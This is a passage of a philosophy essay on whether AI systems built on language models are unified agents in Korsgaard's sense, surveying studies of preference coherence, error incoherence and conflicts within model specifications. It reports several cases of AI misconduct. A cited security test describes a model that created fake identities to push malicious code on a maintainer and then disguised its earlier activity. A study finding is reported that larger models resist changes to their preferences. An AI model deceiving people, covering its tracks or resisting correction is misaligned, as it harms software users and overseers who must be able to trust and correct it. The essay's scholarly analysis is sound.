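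Dung also considers *moral internalism*, the view that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, internalism seems to imply that the superintelligence would be motivated to follow them. Dung answers that internalism is only a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. "This is not comforting," he writes. It would be no more comforting to conclude that the machine is not an agent.

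Dung thinks that critics of the orthogonality thesis need to show that a system must have certain final goals before it can have, or learn, certain abilities. Railton has suggested something close to this. He argues, partly from cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to the rest of the world may depend on each other. Dung replies that this connects intelligence with moral ability, not with moral goals. He thinks the training of current AI systems gives some reason to believe that skill and goals can vary independently, but he leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks whatever its training rewarded.

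### Building the principle in

Engineers could also try to build Kant's principle into a machine. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) expressed the categorical imperative in a formal logic of obligation and implemented it in a theorem prover, software that checks logical proofs. The system can judge moral dilemmas and show how it reached its verdicts. This might be useful, but the system applies the principle because Singh put it there, so it doesn't show that agency leads to morality. The paperclip machine could use the same software just to predict which of its plans Kantians would condemn.

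*Against Coercion* (2026) is closer to Korsgaard because it starts from what agents have in common. It recommends regarding advanced AI systems as digital agents rather than tools if future systems meet its criteria for agency. Biological and digital agents may share some values, so people could respect the autonomy of digital agents and expect the same in return. As with Pauer-Studer's moral community, this gives a reason only to those who need others' respect, and the paperclip machine may be powerful enough to do without it. *Against Coercion* also holds that developers who overwrite or interrupt such an agent's personality without its consent are manipulating it. If the paperclip machine counted as an agent, people who accepted this view would have to give up the most direct way of changing its goal.

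## Whether AI systems with divided motives are agents in the required sense

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no conflicting ends to unify. But most AI systems now in use run on *large language models*, programs that learn from huge amounts of writing to produce text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Developers then train the models further on people's ratings of their answers, and the raters care about several things at once. *Agency and Architectural Limits* mentions accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety. These can conflict, for example when an accurate opinion of a bad business plan would seem impolite. It is disputed whether the resulting tendencies are motives, but they resemble incentives, since each favours a response without always settling what the system does. Korsgaard's argument concerns beings in this position, so it might seem to fit these systems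 better than it fits the paperclip machine.

### What would have to be unified

Korsgaard said that each person is one agent because each has one body and one life to lead. An AI system has no such obvious unit, and at least four things could count as the agent.

One candidate for the agent is the trained model, a very large set of numbers that usually stays fixed once training ends. Thousands of conversations can use it at once. It may help a landlord write a letter in one conversation and help his tenant answer it in another. The two conversations don't compete for a single body, so the model as a whole doesn't have to settle the conflict between them.

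A single running copy is a better candidate. It can write only one reply at a time, so it has to settle its conflicts somehow, as the split-brain patients do. But many copies last only a few minutes, and Korsgaard's case for unity over a whole life relied on careers and friendships, which a copy that answers one question doesn't have. A copy that works for days on a piece of software has more to unify.

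The agent might instead be the character that the developer trains the model to present, with its own name and manner. A character can outlast any one copy, much as Nagel's imagined people outlast their yearly replacements. But one model can present many characters. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie 2026) describes a security test in which Mythos 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, created several fake identities. It used them to try to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and when challenged it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. If each character were an agent, the test would have involved several agents, yet a single plan connected them. It is more natural to say that the running system was the agent, if anything was, and that it used the characters to carry out its plan.

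Finally, several models can work together, with one dividing up a task, others doing the parts and another checking the results. Chai and Railton (2025) note in *Agency in Humans and AI* that a group of agents may itself be capable of agency. Fourie cites Peter French's argument that a corporation is an agent because its organisation chart and decision-making rules turn what its members do into decisions of the company. French's argument is close to what Korsgaard says about Plato's city. Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members, and that we can only treat a company *as if* it had intentions. His objection is more troubling for a group of models, because the members' own intentions are also in doubt.

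Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built on language models lack a stable identity. They say an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, recognisable as the same agent within and across sessions, and largely consistent. Language models make these conditions hard to meet. A model has no record of earlier exchanges unless someone supplies one, the same input can produce different outputs, and small changes in wording can have large effects. Several agents can also run on one model, and the text alone may not show which agent produced a given reply. Supplying the earlier conversation helps, but then the agent's continuity depends on how someone selects and edits that record.

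Korsgaard could accept most of this, since she based a person's unity over time on plans rather than on a deep metaphysical fact. A man with severe amnesia can carry out a plan for months using a notebook, and a system with stored notes might do the same. But other people may control the system's notes. If someone deletes the line that records a promise, the next copy will have no record of having made it. Such a system could have some unity over time, but that unity would be fragile and partly produced by other people.

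### Conflict within a decision and inconsistency between copies

The candidates matter because "divided" can mean different things. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who has to address a company's board in half an hour and wants a punchy paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs. A copy that tends both to follow instructions and to be honest faces a conflict within this one decision.

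Suppose one copy of the system writes the paragraph, while a second copy refuses the same request. The copies are inconsistent with each other, but each may be free of internal conflict, like two bank clerks who make different decisions about the same loan. A single copy might also refuse at first and agree an hour later, although nothing relevant has changed.

Korsgaard's claim that an agent needs a principle of choice applies to the conflict within one decision. Her argument against particularistic willing also applies to the copy that changes its answer. Inconsistency between copies counts against an agent's unity only if the copies are all the same agent.

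Some inconsistency may not come from conflicting motives, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a test in which two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered the same questions five times with the randomness set low. They were highly consistent on mathematical problems but gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions that asked them to predict which emoji went with a tweet. People also waver when choosing emojis, and we don't take that as evidence that their motives are divided.

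### How coherent the models' preferences are

Other experiments test preferences about things that matter more. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, and made each model choose which it would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options reversed, then looked for a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number.

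One test measured how often a model's preferences were circular. A model that prefers a parrot to a piano, a piano to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot has no consistent ranking of the three. Choosing by the toss of a fair coin would make a quarter of all triples of options circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent were. Larger models' choices also fitted a utility function better. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

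Some of the preferences were disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing the model to choose had produced this result. They had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and again on a five-point scale whose midpoint meant "no preference". GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but chose the midpoint for every pair on the five-point scale.

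This means that a forced choice can make a faint leaning, or a habit of answering in a certain way, look like a settled ranking of human lives. The model may still have a preference, though. A man who sincerely says he treats all nationalities alike may lean one way when he has to choose, and Mazeika and colleagues had observed that the model might deny such preferences if asked outright.

Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, changing only the order of the possible answers or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes should not have affected the models' answers, but the answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. Chance is unlikely to explain the shifts, because the researchers had turned the random element off.

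Later studies have found both coherence and instability. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. For each model and subject, a single ranking predicted choices not used to construct it, with an average accuracy of 94 per cent. As its title indicates, the paper also found that such preferences can fail to become incentives for what a model does.

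Most of this work relies on what models say they prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) looked instead at which tasks models choose, and again found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. However, it cites other work from 2026 that found that models' choices were only moderately coherent and that their behaviour often diverged from the values they reported.

A model's preferences also depend on the setting in which people use it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing the setting shifts preferences far more than rewording a question or adjusting the randomness. Rankings across 50 very different outcomes stayed mostly stable, but the rates at which models traded one outcome against another changed by large factors. The shifts were systematic and were greatest in decisions about harm, fairness between groups and the model's own preservation. Even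 a neutral setting produced distinct preferences, not an average of those in the other settings.

A model that shifts in these patterned ways might resemble a judge who is strict in court and indulgent at home, and who could explain why the difference is justified. Or it might have a separate set of habits for each setting, with nothing to connect them. Korsgaard would call only the first kind of model unified, but both could produce the same shifts.

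### Incoherent mistakes

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how consistent models' mistakes are. If a model answers a multiple-choice question 30 times and always gives the same wrong answer, its error is systematic, which statisticians call *bias*. If its answers are scattered over the options, its error comes from *variance*. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and they define a model's *error-incoherence* as the share that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when all the model's errors are consistent, to 1, when none are.

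Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its errors were, even when they compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. In larger Qwen3 models, errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

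If Hägele and colleagues are right, such systems may be less unified than the paperclip machine in an important practical way. But scattered errors need not come from divided motives. An archer with an unsteady hand can aim at one target and still miss in every direction. Most of the tests had a correct answer, so they mainly measure how reliably a model achieves a goal that someone else has set. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to open-ended goals, where there may be no correct answer from which to measure bias.

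They also found that averaging many answers from o4-mini reduced the variance without changing the bias. This resembles a committee that decides by vote. The committee has procedural unity, because it has a way of reaching one decision, but its members still disagree as much as before, and it repeats any mistakes they share.

### Consistent choice and choice on principle

All these experiments measure how consistent a system's choices or errors are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that nothing in the design of a language model guarantees consistency. For example, researchers have to test whether a model gives an option the same weight regardless of its label, as a consistent chooser would. A high score therefore gives researchers new information about the model.

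But a fixed disposition can also be consistent. A kitchen scale never gives a circular ranking of three bags of flour, yet it doesn't choose between them. The two students raise the same difficulty, since both always follow their strongest desire but only one does so on principle. We would have to look at more than the pattern of choices to tell such cases apart.

How a system responds to correction would be one useful kind of evidence. Suppose a system advised a landlord to disclose a fault in a flat but advised a car dealer to hide one, and someone points this out. A system with only a disposition to apologise might apologise and carry on as before. If the system held a principle, we would expect it either to treat one answer as a mistake or to explain why the cases differ. We would also expect it to apply the result to cases nobody had mentioned, such as a fault in a boat. Korsgaard's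 idea of a provisionally universal principle requires something like this, because an exception has to change the principle.

Evidence could also come from inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues read models' utilities from their internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. This suggests that the models represent how they rank outcomes, but a scale's pointer also represents weight, and a scale is not an agent. Stronger evidence would come from finding where a model represents a principle such as honesty, altering that representation, and seeing the model's choices change in all the cases the principle covers and few others. The model's explanations of its choices should change too. If they didn't, the principle it cited would probably not be what determined those choices.

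Even this might not convince everyone, because training could produce dispositions to accept correction and to give matching explanations. A Humean would say that holding a principle is just having enough of these dispositions. Korsgaard thinks it also involves regarding the principle as one's own, which nobody can observe from outside. But we can't observe this in other people either, and we still credit them with principles, largely because of how they respond when challenged.

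### Arguments that these systems are not agents

Several philosophers think such tests would miss what AI systems lack. Jo, in *Can AI Will?*, starts from Kant's claim that the words "I think" must be able to accompany all my thoughts, and argues that desires need a similar "I will". A being is a moral agent only if it has desires of its own, ascribes them to itself and unites them by giving itself laws. In Jo's view, present systems only mimic this, just as submarines operate under water but don't swim. This view is close to Korsgaard's own account, and if it is right, uniting the outputs of a system that has no desires would not make it an agent. But Jo sets aside any technical assessment of current models, which leaves open how we could tell whether a system meets these conditions.

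Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, also denies that existing systems act intentionally, because they lack mental states. Semler reaches this conclusion whether having beliefs and desires depends on how a thing's behaviour is best interpreted or on its internal representations. The experiments on preferences bear on both views, since a system whose rankings predicted its behaviour in every setting would be much easier to interpret as wanting things. Semler doesn't think moral agency requires consciousness, and allows that a future system could be a moral agent.

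Another objection relates to Korsgaard's comparison of an agent to a giraffe, which is always making itself. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that a language model is not produced, or even directly affected, by its own activity. They add that it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. The first point is persuasive for the trained model, which a conversation doesn't change, but weaker for a running copy, because the copy's earlier words become part of what it responds to next. A copy that has said it will check its sources may then check them partly because it said so.

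*Agency and Architectural Limits* traces the problem to training. To learn from people's ratings, a system needs a single score for each answer, so accuracy, politeness and safety all become amounts of the same thing, and none of them can remain a line the system won't cross. But a system trained on a single score doesn't have to end up using a single measure itself. A pupil whose essays each get one mark may still learn that she must never copy. Hägele and colleagues also point out that language models are not naturally optimisers and that making them into optimisers takes considerable effort.

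Chai and Railton avoid a simple verdict. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing the world and oneself
- having goals
- expecting results
- making decisions
- planning
- learning
- doing all this without outside control

On this account, even a robotic vacuum cleaner has a little agency. The account lists regulating oneself by norms among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents, and Korsgaard's argument requires a capacity like this. Fourie separates legal from moral agency for a related reason. A company can make contracts whatever its inner motives are, and Fourie thinks the law might one day treat an AI system the same way, even if no such system is a moral agent. So we could reasonably call a system an agent for many purposes even if it isn't one in Korsgaard's sense.

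### Whether a developer's constitution could unify a system

Some developers write documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. Anthropic calls the one it published in January 2026 a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model specification. Could such a document unify an AI system into an agent, as Korsgaard thinks a constitution does for a city or a person?

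To unify a model's motives, a specification would first have to settle conflicts between values. Zhang and colleagues tested this by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. Twelve models from four developers answered them, and in over 70,000 cases their answers diverged widely. Models from different companies might differ because their makers want different things, so the more relevant result concerns five OpenAI models that shared one specification. Three models, including one of those five, judged whether the answers complied with it. On a random sample of requests, all five answers were judged non-compliant or doubtful 1.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent on requests where the five models disagreed strongly. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues found principles in the specification that directly contradicted each other.

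The three judges agreed only moderately, partly because they read the principles differently. Their disagreement weakens any precise estimate of how often the models broke their rules, but it supports the criticism that the document was unclear.

A document can contain contradictions and still be a constitution. National constitutions contain them, and countries stay united because courts decide how to handle them and people accept the decisions. Similarly, a model's specification could include rules for which principle prevails or how to weigh competing principles. If the model reliably settled its conflicts by these rules, it would have something like procedural unity.

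Korsgaard also requires the agent to identify with its constitution. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, doubt that current AI systems can do this. They compare these systems to people formed by severely oppressive upbringings, because others impose values on them through training and the systems can't critically revise those values. On Korsgaard's terms, such a system would resemble Harriet Smith under Emma's direction.

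The origin of a principle doesn't settle whether it is an agent's own. Nobody chooses her first values, and a woman who learned honesty from her parents can make it her own by reflecting on it. But an AI system's training may shape both its values and the way it reflects on them. If a developer rewards a model for saying that it endorses its constitution, we learn very little when it says so. A child's upbringing also shapes how she reflects, but she meets friends, teachers and strangers who disagree with her parents. A model's endorsement would mean more if it had met serious objections to the document, if training had not rewarded it for agreeing, and if it sometimes rejected a principle for reasons that it then applied elsewhere. A developer who allowed this would have to accept that the model might reject principles the developer cared about.

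### What would follow from division or unity

Having divided motives doesn't by itself exclude an AI system from Korsgaard's argument, since the argument begins with people whose motives conflict. The system would fall outside the argument if it couldn't choose between its incentives on a principle, because then it wouldn't be an agent and nothing would commit it to anything. Inconsistent answers are weak evidence of this inability, because weak-willed people are inconsistent too and Korsgaard counts them as agents.

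Mazeika and colleagues find more coherence in more capable models, but greater coherence would at most lead a system to treat like cases alike, which does not require it to adopt universal principles. A model that consistently valued one nationality's lives at a tenth of another's would be perfectly coherent, and a model with an error-incoherence of 0 could make the same terrible mistake every time. A system can also end a conflict between honesty and obedience by giving up honesty. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to having their preferences changed, so a system with coherent but bad values might be harder to correct.

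There is a better argument for the hope that becoming a unified agent limits what an AI system can aim at, and it relies on the fact that models run as many copies. A person considering a false promise can tell herself that most other people won't do the same. A copy of an AI model often can't, because thousands of other copies may face similar requests and are likely to respond in similar ways. If it deceives a user whenever this seems useful, so will many of the others, and people will stop believing any of them. The copy therefore has a practical reason to ask something like Kant's question, whether its maxim would still work if every copy acted on it.

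This reason applies only if the copy cares what happens to the other copies, and only to deception that people are likely to discover. It also covers fewer beings than the moral law does. Like Thrasymachus's thieves, the copies could agree on a principle that suited all of them and still give no weight to the people they deal with.
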